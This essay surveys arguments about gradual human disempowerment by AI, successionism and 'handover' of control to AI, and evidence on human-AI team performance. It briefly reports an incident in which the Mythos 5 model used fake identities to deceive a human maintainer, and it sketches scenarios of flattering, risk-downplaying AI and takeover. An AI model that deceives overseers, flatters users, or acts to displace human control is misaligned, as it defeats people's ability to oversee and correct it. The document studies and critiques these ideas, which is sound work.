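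Sienicki and Sienicki count people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost every realistic means of regaining their influence. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how a government might lose those means. Policy myopia is the habit of dealing with visible crises while neglecting slower, less visible dangers. AI systems that compete for attention would make it worse. Repeated emergencies would take up the money and experts needed for long-term work, until officials could no longer challenge the AI's recommendations. Meanwhile, the AI would keep applying the values of the period when people built it.

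In Sahoo's simulation, people's ability to govern falls past the point of no return in 15 to 20 years. Giving people ways to contest decisions, and reserving some attention for high-impact problems, delays this to 25 to 35 years but does not prevent it. The simulation models institutions that do not exist yet, so its dates deserve little weight. Its more useful idea is that safeguards need skilled people to operate them, and those skills may fade before anyone needs the safeguards. Sahoo therefore recommends protecting budgets for prevention and requiring people to deliberate over some decisions themselves, even though this would be slower.

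### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that accounts like this one leave out how people would react. They include only feedback loops that make matters worse, but real societies also push back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters demanded protection from AI in their 2023 strike. Many of the workers AI displaces will be skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than weavers were. Countries would also develop differently, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions.

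People's expectations can change what happens, as when a sound bank fails because its customers believe it is failing and withdraw their money. Jedlička argues that, similarly, if many people believed AI was about to overtake them, they could form movements strong enough to redirect or stop its development. Expecting to lose control might then help people prevent that loss. Jedlička calls this reaction a "social singularity", as distinct from the technological singularity, the point at which AI progress itself is supposed to transform everything.

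This is a good objection to the idea of a smooth worldwide slide, but a weaker one to the claim that people would eventually lose. Kulveit and colleagues do consider countries that hold back, and expect them to fall behind economically. Christiano also expected popular reform movements, but thought they would be poorly aimed. Jedlička grants that a failed revolt can strengthen those in power, that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that disempowerment might go on for a long time before any upheaval.

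Another weakness of his examples is that the screenwriters had leverage because the studios needed scripts, whereas the argument is about what happens when employers no longer need the people who are protesting. Resistance is most likely to succeed while firms and governments still depend on human work. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether enough people would act during that period, even though many of them would be enjoying rising pay if the simplified wage model is right.

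### Would aligned AI help people stop it?

If alignment succeeded, people could ask a truthful AI where things were heading and then change course. Carl Shulman made an early version of this objection in the comments under Christiano's essay. He thought people with fairly well aligned AI would use it to make better aligned AI and undo most of the damage, so they were unlikely to remain only partly in control.

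In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Tom Davidson says he expects power to end up with a small group of people. When wages disappear, the money goes to whoever owns the firms and machines, and by default the owners are people. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would have truthful AI to warn them, and they are few enough to reach an agreement. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite successful alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. In the LessWrong debate about *Gradual Disempowerment*, another critic asks how shareholders would lose the ability to spend their own profits, and wants to see a simple story, plausible at every step, in which no human ends up with the power.

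In reply to some of this, one of the paper's co-authors said in that debate that shareholders already know little about what their companies do, and that granting legal rights to AI systems would probably be the most important change. Kulveit, another co-author, responds in *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* by asking whom the AI would be aligned to. A powerful company or government will probably have built it, and by then weaker AI systems will already have reduced people's role in those institutions. An AI that faithfully serves a ministry may therefore not serve the citizens or even the minister.

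In the comments on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, another co-author goes further and doubts that even a perfectly loyal AI for every person would be enough. For example, several towns in an arms race might each have a brilliant AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate peace, but they might instead commit in advance to threats that make peace impossible. A town with a less capable diplomat might also refuse any deal for fear of being outmanoeuvred later. The co-author is not certain of this, and says the disagreement depends on whether cooperation gets easier or harder when everyone becomes smarter together.

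Davidson also tried to make the best case for the other side, and found it more convincing than he had expected. In his scenario, about twenty companies compete to sell AI, and products that flatter their users and play down long-term risks sell better than truthful ones. People who hand over more decisions to AI get ahead of their neighbours and adopt beliefs that justify their choice. Those who insist on truthful AI use less of it and own a shrinking share of the economy. This scenario comes close to the story the other critic asked for, but it depends on AI staying slightly misaligned for years while millions of AI systems work on fixing the problem.

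The critics have the stronger argument on whether every human being would lose power to well-aligned AI. Nobody has yet explained convincingly how all the owners and rulers would lose control of systems that served them honestly. But the outcome the critics think more likely is also worrying. If a few hundred people decided the future, nearly everyone else would have lost control of it, and in much the same way, because AI would have made their work, and therefore their consent, unnecessary. An adviser loyal to each citizen might change that, if citizens could get one, which a later section discusses.

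### What would show who is right?

Nobody has a good measure of human influence yet. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's share of GDP, the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes, how much widely viewed content people create, and how complicated laws have become. *Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes an index for culture:

*Index* = *w*<sub>p</sub>*π*<sub>p</sub> + *w*<sub>s</sub>*π*<sub>s</sub> + *w*<sub>r</sub>*π*<sub>r</sub> + *w*<sub>d</sub>*π*<sub>d</sub>

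The four *π* terms stand for how much popular culture people produce, how much they select, how far they interact with each other rather than with AI, and how diverse AI-made and AI-selected culture is. The weights *w* add up to 1, and each country would choose its own, so a government could favour whichever term looked best. The index could also stay high while human artists made work mainly to suit recommendation algorithms. Defining gradual disempowerment is a problem in narrower fields too. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that would define it within military AI.

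*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest measurement so far, concerns individuals. It used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that might distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgements or take over personal decisions. Severe cases of the most common problem, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Some people had Claude write their romantic messages word for word, and a few who sent AI-drafted messages later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

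In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, and users rated them more favourably than average. The rise may be partly due to a change in who sends ratings. The favourable ratings matter more, because a company that trains its models on what users like could weaken users' judgement without meaning to. But none of this measures whether people are losing influence over governments or markets, which can happen even if they make good decisions about their own lives.

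Better evidence would come from countries where AI starts to replace workers on a large scale. If labour's share of GDP stays near 60% there, the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe has not begun. If it falls and they are right, governments should become less responsive to citizens even where citizens grow richer, starting where AI firms pay most of the tax. If Jedlička is right, outcomes should vary more, and some countries should reverse course without suffering much for it. If Davidson is right, owners should keep control, so shareholders could still halt a project that their AI managers wanted, and national leaders could make and keep agreements to hold back.

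Researchers could test the disagreement about cooperation much sooner. They could give groups with conflicting interests AI negotiators, each acting only for its own group, and measure whether the groups settle more or fewer disputes as the negotiators become more capable.

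## Would it be bad if digital minds succeeded us?

How bad it would be for people to lose control depends partly on who gained it. Successionists hope for digital minds wiser and happier than people, unlike the indifferent AI that Yudkowsky and Soares fear. They think humanity should accept such minds as its heirs or even hurry to build them.

Some people in Silicon Valley have held this view for years. At Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015, Google's co-founder Larry Page called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life forms, a story retold in Scott Alexander's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), on the blog Astral Codex Ten. In September 2025 Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market research firm, held an invitation-only symposium in New York about building a "worthy successor" to humanity. Employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, according to Vox's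 *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told Vox's reporter that human extinction would be acceptable because AI has learned from human writing, so the human spirit would in some sense live on.

Successionists often treat four claims as one: that succession is inevitable, that digital minds could live as well as people or better, that preferring humans is mere favoritism, and that humans have no right to decide for the cosmos. The claims need separate answers because someone could accept one and reject the rest; they might, for example, think succession is inevitable and dread it.

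### Is succession inevitable?

The clearest argument comes from Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who helped found reinforcement learning, the training of AI through trial and reward. In an interview with Patel, Sutton gave it in four steps:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
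3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that power will pass either to AI or to "AI-enabled, augmented humans". Sutton would therefore count it as succession if people with much better minds ended up in charge, though Engelbart would have considered that a good outcome. Even if every step of Sutton's argument holds, it doesn't establish whether digital minds or augmented people would decide the future.

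The steps are also less certain than Sutton suggests. The lack of a world government makes restraint difficult, but countries have held back promising technologies without one. The economist Robin Hanson, who is sympathetic to digital successors, complains in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), an essay for Quillette, that fear has greatly restrained nuclear energy and genetic engineering. AI may be harder to restrain because it makes money sooner and helps armies, but Hanson's examples are evidence against inevitability. The evidence for the last step is mixed, since humans dominate less intelligent animals but the most intelligent humans don't run most countries. A superintelligence would have a far larger advantage than any clever person has, so the step is plausible for AI, but not certain.

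David Shapiro, a writer who used to believe in succession, offers a weaker reply in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026). He argues that nobody will invest in humanity's replacement because people want to survive. But investors could fund that replacement just by seeking cheaper workers, as Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment explains. Shapiro admits that many small acts of delegation might displace people, and says only that he isn't convinced.

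Sutton also wants people to feel proud. In a February 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, he urged them to embrace AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He describes four great stages of the universe, from dust to stars, then planets, then life, which is now producing designed beings. People can have children without understanding how intelligence works, whereas designers would understand the minds they made and could improve them on purpose. But today's AI doesn't fit this description, because developers train models without knowing in any detail how those models think. In that respect, developers are more like parents than Sutton allows.

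Patel accepted all four steps of Sutton's argument but did not share his cheerfulness about succession. He pointed out that a Russian in the 1900s could reasonably have wanted to be rid of the tsar, but should still have asked what sort of change the Bolsheviks offered before supporting them. Sutton grants that succession could turn out well or badly, so it matters a great deal what the successors would be like.

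### Could digital minds have better lives?

A being has moral status if what happens to it matters for its own sake. A dog has moral status and a bicycle doesn't, and many philosophers think this is because the dog can have experiences, especially pleasure and pain. This criterion doesn't obviously require a biological body. If one computer could feel joy, another might feel more of it, for longer, using less energy, and there could be trillions of such computers.

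Faggella's answer to this question is the most attractive part of his view. He compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that now carries it. He asks why we should insist on the old torch if AI could carry the flame to other galaxies and have kinds of bliss that no human brain can produce. In Sutner's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, Faggella defines a worthy successor as an entity that surpasses all of humanity in capability, intelligence, ability to survive "and (subsequently) moral value".

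The word "subsequently" assumes that moral value follows from capability, and nobody knows whether it does. Alexander describes two possibilities. Consciousness may be a basic feature of information processing, in which case any AI able to outcompete people would be at least as conscious as they are. Or it may come with only a few kinds of useful processing, and AI may use the other kinds. He notes that human consciousness seems closely tied to brain waves, which AI models lack. This is weak evidence, since brain waves may just be how neurons happen to do the job. But if the second possibility is true, digital successors could fill the galaxy with factories and libraries while nobody experienced any of it. By Faggella's own standard, this would be about the worst possible outcome, even though it might look like a success from the outside.

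Asking an AI whether it is conscious won't settle the question. A model trained on billions of pages of people describing their feelings can describe feelings whether or not it has any, and its developers can train it to affirm or deny them. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings, but they need a theory of consciousness to know what to look for, and the leading theories disagree about what a conscious machine would need. The title of Faggella's interview with the astronomer Martin Rees, *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, explicitly makes stepping aside conditional on consciousness.

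Consciousness wouldn't be enough either, because a conscious mind can be miserable. Alexander would also want successors to be distinct individuals and to care about art, philosophy and science. Some of this would appear in any capable mind, since even an AI that wanted only paperclips would have to study physics. Music might not, because it may be a by-product of how human brains developed, and an AI trained hard towards a single goal would have no use for it.

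Alexander contrasts two ways machines could succeed humanity. In one, robots with recognisable hopes settle the galaxy, quarrel about politics, put up monuments and remember humans fondly. In the other, an unconscious AI kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. He expects something in between, which he could regard as "basically fine" or catastrophic depending on the details.

Yudkowsky and Soares think happy minds are so rare among possible minds that training is unlikely to produce one by accident. Hanson (2025) writes in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* that joy is probably common. Neither side has much evidence. But an AI that took power from people would have done so by being good at strategy, and nobody would have checked it for joy or curiosity first. If an AI that does not value humans took charge, Faggella and Sutton might therefore regret it too.

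Vox reports that successionists consider it wrong to align AI with human values. But a company that can't reliably make its models honest can't reliably make them joyful or curious either. Alexander similarly concludes that making a successor people could be proud of takes much the same work as making one they could trust.

The cosmic view is also a reason for patience. Stars will shine for many billions of years. A thousand years spent finding out whether digital minds are conscious would be one ten-millionth of the next ten billion. A successionist should accept that delay even if it improved the odds of a good outcome only slightly. The lost time matters less than the risk that humanity destroys itself in the meantime.

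Even if digital minds would have better lives, it wouldn't follow that people should make way for them. Few people think that another family has a claim on their house because it is happier than they are. Shapiro rightly calls the step from "superior" to "must take over the cosmos" a non sequitur.

### Is preferring humans just partiality?

Hanson, who worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, thinks fear of AI is mostly an old fear of strangers. In his view AIs are "literally our descendants", but people picture them as an invading alien civilisation. He uses "genes" to mean whatever shapes the behaviour of someone's descendants, and argues that for at least ten thousand years most human genes in this sense have been in culture rather than DNA. Developers are now giving AI human culture, including laughter, friendship, music and law, and AIs will pass it on to the AIs they build.

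He compares worried people to someone who forbids people to leave Earth because space settlers would one day outnumber those who stayed. The settlers don't exist yet, and they would be descendants of people on Earth, so it makes no sense to treat them as rivals.

Hanson's strongest argument, from *AI fear is mostly fear of future* on his blog Overcoming Bias, is that anyone who fears AI because its values may drift out of control seems to have the same reason to fear their own biological descendants. He assumes that human cultures can take very different forms, that they have changed about as fast as technology and the economy, and that this pace will probably rise more than fiftyfold within the next century or so. If he is right, people's descendants will soon have values that people today would find strange, even if nobody builds another AI. The change might come so fast that these descendants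 live alongside their elders and have more power than they do.

Hanson uses the same point against Yudkowsky and Soares. They argue that nobody can predict what a trained mind will want once it is powerful, so it will probably kill people and live a life of no value. Hanson replies that by this argument we would have to condemn any descendants changed by selection or training. He also suspects that we can learn something about what a mind will want from its training, and that people would keep some influence after the beginning. They might have a long time to watch how AIs behave and reward those that behave well.

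The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes the charge of prejudice seriously in his essay series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*. In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, he shows that part of the charge is wrong. Yudkowsky and people who share his worries are generally willing to care about digital minds that can feel, and they don't object to minds made of silicon. Fear of difference also isn't always prejudice. If Bob differs from his neighbours in liking murder, they have good reason to worry when he gains power.

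So the dispute is about whether AIs are more dangerous than future humans. Carlsmith thinks Hanson moves too quickly from "companies will train AIs to fit into a human economy" to "AIs will have values like ours". Hanson also assumes that laws protecting people would still work once AIs held most of the hard power. The July 2026 incident is a small example of the first problem. Mythos 5 could do human work, but it also used fake identities to deceive a human maintainer.

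Hanson has challenged people to explain why future humans would share more of their values than AIs would. One answer is shared biology. Cultures have disagreed about almost everything, but their members have all felt hunger and pain, and nearly all have loved their children. Culture shapes those feelings but doesn't replace them. AI learns from descriptions of the feelings, which may or may not give it anything similar. Genetic engineering could eventually weaken this answer by letting people change the feelings.

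Carlsmith finds the other half of Hanson's argument harder to dismiss. If human values would drift until our descendants made a world that was worthless by our standards, someone who cares about the future would have a reason to guide human change as well as AI. That conclusion is uncomfortable, but it gives us little reason to relax about AI. Hanson replies that people today are glad the ancient Greeks didn't fix everyone's values permanently. But nearly any being would be glad of the process that gave it its values, even one that wanted to fill the universe with suffering.

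Carlsmith suggests asking instead whether the Greeks would be glad if they thought it through. Aristotle defended slavery. If a full explanation would have persuaded him that slavery was wrong, then by his own standards later generations did well to abolish it. Hanson can't use this comforting account of moral change, because he believes that values change mostly through competition and accident rather than reasoning. He has to say that the Greeks might be horrified by us even after full reflection, and that we should let our descendants horrify us in the same way, but he doesn't give a good reason why we should.

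Carlsmith remains uneasy about controlling other minds, and part of that unease seems justified. Developers keep changing an AI's mind after it exists, rather than creating it with its final values in place. If that mind has moral status, changing it needs a justification. Choosing to create one kind of person rather than another is different, because it doesn't brainwash the person who never existed.

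Alexander tests the charge of partiality by imagining an alien fleet. The aliens are conscious individuals, more advanced than humans, and they plan to kill everyone and take the Earth. He bets that even Larry Page would say people should stop them if they can. He adds that Native Americans weren't racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. Alexander argues that everyone has basic rights to life, liberty and property. This rule isn't partial to humans, since it would also protect peaceful aliens from a human fleet.

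A takeover would violate people's rights more clearly than a gentle replacement would. A commenter on *Alignment and succession*, a critique of successionism, imagines people who get to know a compassionate and poetic AI and choose to let it carry on after them instead of having children. If everyone chose freely, it's hard to say whom this would wrong. It would be different if companies had designed their AIs to be more appealing than children, and companies that profit from users' attachment have an incentive to do that.

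### Do humans have a right to decide for the cosmos?

Sutton warned Patel that humans should not feel entitled to always get their way because they were here first. He said that most people already have no say over atomic bombs or governments. In his view, trying to dictate the whole future is "kind of aggressive" and causes conflict, because people want different futures. He would rather people worked on their own lives and families, which they can control.

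Patel answered with the example of parents. Good parents try to raise a daughter to be honest and to refuse to do harm, but they don't decide that she will run Intel. People could likewise try to make AI honest and unwilling to do harm without planning the next thousand years.

A more direct answer is that building a superintelligence is not a local goal. If humanity has no right to choose the future of the cosmos, a single company certainly doesn't, and it would be choosing for everyone else. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) points out in *Humble Superintelligence* that when an outcome needs only one person's action, a single believer can bring it about even if 99% of people think it's a mistake. His warning is about how to design AI, but it applies equally to AI developers. Sutton himself said that change should be voluntary rather than imposed on people.

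By that test, public opinion matters, and surveys suggest that most people haven't volunteered. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which eight in ten Americans wanted AI kept under human control. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, though Americans worried much more about people using AI to harm others. These figures aren't direct evidence about succession, because someone could want AI under control today and still welcome a wise digital heir in five hundred years.

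Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 Americans about the futures that AI developers hope for. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, reports that Americans do not find Silicon Valley's visions of utopia desirable. Answers probably depend heavily on how pollsters describe such unfamiliar futures, and Americans are a small part of humanity. Even so, successionists who want a voluntary transition still have most of their persuading to do.

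### Sharing the world, or handing it over

If AI were conscious, we would have a moral reason not to keep control of it. Sutton has argued that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*. A world where humans gave orders to trillions of feeling minds might be worse than one where those minds were free.

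In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom point out that some digital minds might get far more well-being than humans from the same resources. On an impartial calculation, it could then be best to give such minds everything and leave people to starve. But they note that a compromise with a very unequal split could satisfy both sides almost completely. If digital minds received 99.99% of all resources and humans 0.01%, the digital minds would lose almost nothing. If the economy had grown a millionfold, the humans would still have a hundred times what the world produces today.

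This arrangement would be hard to improve on as a way to divide wealth, but it is less satisfactory for dividing power, because people with a ten-thousandth of the resources would depend on the owners of the rest to honour the agreement. A later section covers whether property rights or votes could protect them.

Schwitzgebel suggests that the idea of a contest between humans and AI may rest on too narrow a view of humanity, since a superintelligent AI might *be* humanity, or at least much of what is worth preserving in it. He would like such an AI to be humble, cautious and unwilling to act without others' support. He compares it to a professor who knows far more about Kant than any undergraduate but accepts that a student may be right on some point. He also imagines a superintelligence that values humans as a nature lover values wild animals, and leaves them alone. A commenter on his essay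 warned that such an AI might come to value natural beauty over the wishes of less powerful beings, such as people, and Schwitzgebel was inclined to agree.

Calling the successors human doesn't remove the problem for people who aren't among them. Torres (2026) argues in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that many technologists who reject AI successionism still want posthumans to replace our species, provided that the posthumans are transformed versions of themselves. Someone who had neither the money nor the wish to transform might not care much whether the minds that displaced them had started out as software or as wealthy people.

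In late 2026 the argument shifted towards "handover", in which humanity survives but entrusts its direction to AI. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) wants AI to make most high-stakes decisions once people have aligned and thoroughly tested it. These AIs would keep revising their values as they reflected. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes a recent essay in which Alexander says he would rather let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction, if people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that it was aligned, what democracy would then mean, and when most of humanity would get to consent.

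Nobody knows how many AI developers favour handover. Teslo estimates that 30–40% of the AI safety community does, a figure that Williams (2026) repeats in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, rejected the idea in late November. Williams doubts his disavowal, based on inference from Amodei's writings and on statements by other Anthropic leaders.

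The best reason to hand control to AI is that people have been badly wrong about morality before, and a wiser mind might correct our mistakes as we would like to have corrected Aristotle's. But people could get much of that benefit by asking for the AI's advice and keeping the power to refuse it. If people handed over decisions but could take them back, they would only be delegating, and could still be in control by Chin and colleagues' definition. If they couldn't take the decisions back, a single mistake in judging the AI's character would be permanent.

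## Do people working with AI beat AI alone?

People would lose little by keeping the power to refuse an AI's advice if their judgement usually improved the result, as Licklider hoped it would. In most experiments so far, people have done better with AI than without it. But when the AI alone did better than the person alone, it usually also did better than the two together.

In chess, teams of people and computers were for some years stronger than the best programs alone. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, and a year later he played a match in which both players could consult a computer. In 2005, two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any mixture of people and machines, against a field that included grandmasters with their own computers. Kasparov attributed their win to how well they directed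 the machines.

The chess programs of that time calculated well but misjudged slow, strategic positions, so a person could correct them. Later programs judged those positions better than any grandmaster, and a player who overruled them usually chose a worse move. By the late 2010s, people added little or nothing to the programs' play. In correspondence chess, where players may consult programs for days, nearly all top-level games now end in draws.

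### When a person improves the result

The pattern extends well beyond chess. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. To compare results across tasks, they used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. Human-AI teams scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever partner was better alone. Compared with the better partner alone, teams did better when that partner was the person (*g* = 0.46) and worse when it was the AI (*g* = −0.54).

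In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, people working with AI did worse than the AI alone on one task and better on another, though the design and the AI's accuracy were the same. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know more about a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

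Some invented numbers show how hard it is to improve on a stronger partner. Suppose a doctor and an AI answer the same 100 questions. Both are right on 65, only the AI is right on 25, only the doctor is right on 5, and both are wrong on 5. The AI alone scores 90 and the doctor alone 70. The doctor then sees the AI's answers and decides whether to change her own. If she keeps her answer in a fraction *c* of the cases where only she is right, and in a fraction *w* of the cases where only the AI is right, the team scores

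*T* = 90 + 5*c* − 25*w*

A doctor who always chose correctly would bring the team to 95. One who kept 80% of her right answers and only 20% of her wrong ones would bring it to 89, which is 19 points better than she could do alone but one point worse than the AI. To beat the AI, she must be more than five times as likely to keep a right answer as a wrong one. If a better AI got 198 of 200 questions right, and the doctor got one of the other two right, she would have to be more than 59 times as likely.

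Real doctors are nowhere near five times as likely to stick to a right answer as to a wrong one. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians raised their accuracy from 71% to 83% with an AI's help. When the AI gave a citation that supported its answer, physicians who had been wrong accepted correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% without such a citation. But physicians who had been right resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time with such a citation, compared with 92% without one. The citations made physicians more likely to accept the AI's advice, but not much better at judging when to accept it. With or without them, physicians were only about one and a half times as likely to stick to a right answer as to a wrong one.

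### Have newer systems changed this?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which writes text and makes images, and found much the same result. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53, from 1,955 comparisons) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because few researchers test the AI by itself, and it shrinks to −0.20 when the most unusual experiments are excluded.

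Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, though other features of those experiments might explain the difference. The researchers on this project divided their own work the same way. They chose the question and the rules for including papers, and AI agents then searched for papers, read them and extracted the numbers.

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, had 101 American physicians write treatment plans for real questions that family doctors had sent to specialists. Specialists had already rated thousands of possible actions, so plans lost marks for harmful advice and for leaving out something important. Physicians who could consult GPT-5.4 wrote better plans than those who couldn't use AI, but scored below leading AI models working alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes three other randomised trials, none of which showed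 a clear advantage for doctors with AI over the AI alone.

The physicians in Wu and colleagues' study lost marks mostly by leaving things out of their plans, often including appropriate suggestions from the AI. If they had added every AI suggestion to their own ideas, their plans would have outscored both the ones they wrote and the AI's. The physicians therefore knew things the AI had missed, but they and the AI combined their knowledge badly.

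Human judgement does worse in forecasting. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) scored predictions by how far the stated probabilities were from what happened, so lower scores are better. Four AI models scored between 4.6 and 7.1, and people alone scored 14.7. People who made their own guess and then checked it with AI scored 31.7, worse than people without AI. Only nine people did this, too few to show that checking is generally harmful, but they used AI the way many companies recommend.

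The best evidence on the other side is *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026), which analysed 667 people's answers to questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People alone got 55.5% right and GPT-4o alone got 71%, but people who could discuss a question with GPT-4o did better than either. They improved even on questions that GPT-4o could not solve alone, so they weren't just copying its answers. In a second dataset, people who received an AI's advice but couldn't reply to it did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong.

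Conversation therefore seems to help, and people who were good at inferring what the AI knew benefited more from it. But GPT-4o is an old model by late 2026, and people could still contribute a lot when working with it. Wu and colleagues used a much stronger model. The physicians who used it exchanged messages with it fewer than two times per case on average, and longer exchanges did not predict better plans.

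People can also help by making different mistakes from AI. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) explains that a weaker forecaster whose errors are unrelated to everyone else's can add more to a group than a stronger one who repeats the group's view. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of people and AI models beat groups of only people or only AI models.

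This is a reason to keep people involved while their errors remain different from the AI's, but a weaker reason to let them make the final decision, because each doctor's opinion is only one of several in a pooled diagnosis. Other AI systems might also supply different errors. When Wu and colleagues had AI models review each other's plans, teams of models from different companies did better than teams from one company.

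### What AI companies' own researchers still do

Long projects are harder to test than single questions because somebody has to choose the next step many times. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that models usually match or beat the skilled people tested on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. This compares AI with people working without AI, not with people who use it.

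OpenAI has published some of the most detailed figures on working together. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from September, the company reported that more than half of its agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. These lengths are estimates of how long a person would take. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the company's November figures for tasks that agents finished with no human help:

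| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate also varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but at 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so improvement in the models may not explain the whole rise.

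People with AI still beat AI alone here, because agents working unaided failed at about two thirds of the longer tasks. People also supplied most of the direction. OpenAI says its staff set research priorities, choose which results to pursue and decide whether to pause or release a system. It also says high-level planning makes up a tiny part of what its agents write.

That advantage may not last long. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), researchers interviewed by OpenAI complained about the agents' judgement and said that the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people. But for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, they said an AI agent had helped produce key insights. One researcher had "no confidence" of staying ahead of AI on ideas.

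### Could people still earn a living?

Economists say that AI complements people when it makes their work more valuable, and substitutes for them when it does the work in their place. The same agent can do both. If a research project takes ten hours and agents can do nine of them almost instantly, the researcher can finish ten projects in the time that one used to take. The remaining hour then limits how much gets done, so employers will pay more for someone who can do it. OpenAI expects the work that is hardest to automate to limit its progress in this way. If agents learn to do the last hour too, employers don't need to pay the researcher more than the agents cost.

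Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, thinks companies have too much incentive to build machines that replace workers. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person, he argues that people lose bargaining power when machines imitate them but remain indispensable when machines extend what they can do. Engineers like to measure machines against human performance, managers find it easier to put a machine into an existing job than to invent a new way of working, and the United States taxes wages more heavily than income from capital. People who have lost their bargaining power can no longer insist on a different course, which is the trap in the title.

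Better taxes and goals might slow this down. Brynjolfsson is right that the best uses of a new machine are often things nobody did before, but his advice works best for machines that do one thing. Chess programs went from partners to replacements just by improving, without being redesigned. A general-purpose agent that helps a programmer today may be able to do the whole job next year.

People might still find work even if AI became better at everything, because of comparative advantage. This is the principle that it pays to give each job to whoever gives up least by doing it. Suppose a clerk checks 30 invoices an hour, and an AI system checks 600 an hour on a rented computer. The AI needs only a twentieth of an hour to do an hour of the clerk's work, which limits what anyone will pay her:

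highest wage = hourly rent of the computer × computer hours needed to replace one hour of her work

While computers are scarce, drug companies bid their rent up to $400 an hour. Checking an hour's worth of her invoices by computer then costs $20, so a firm saves money by hiring her at $18, even though the AI is twenty times as fast. But other companies see the high rents and build more computers, and the rent falls. If the clerk needs $90 a day to live on, her position changes like this:

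| Rent of the computer per hour | Clerk's highest wage per hour | Hours of work to earn $90 |
|---|---|---|
| $400 | $20.00 | 4.5 |
| $100 | $5.00 | 18 |
| $10 | $0.50 | 180 |

Comparative advantage guarantees that she can find work in every row, but not that the work will pay enough to live on. In the last row, it doesn't. AI might also make food and housing cheaper, which would help her, unless AI firms were competing for the land and energy needed to produce them.

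Formal models of the economy after AGI mostly disagree about whether people would keep some work that machines can't do. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh rank tasks by complexity and let machines take over harder and harder ones. If there are always enough harder tasks that people can do, wages might rise for ever. If human abilities have a limit and machines reach it, wages collapse, and they might fall earlier if automation outpaces investment. OpenAI's figures show that machines are quickly becoming able to do harder tasks, but they can't show how many harder tasks are left.

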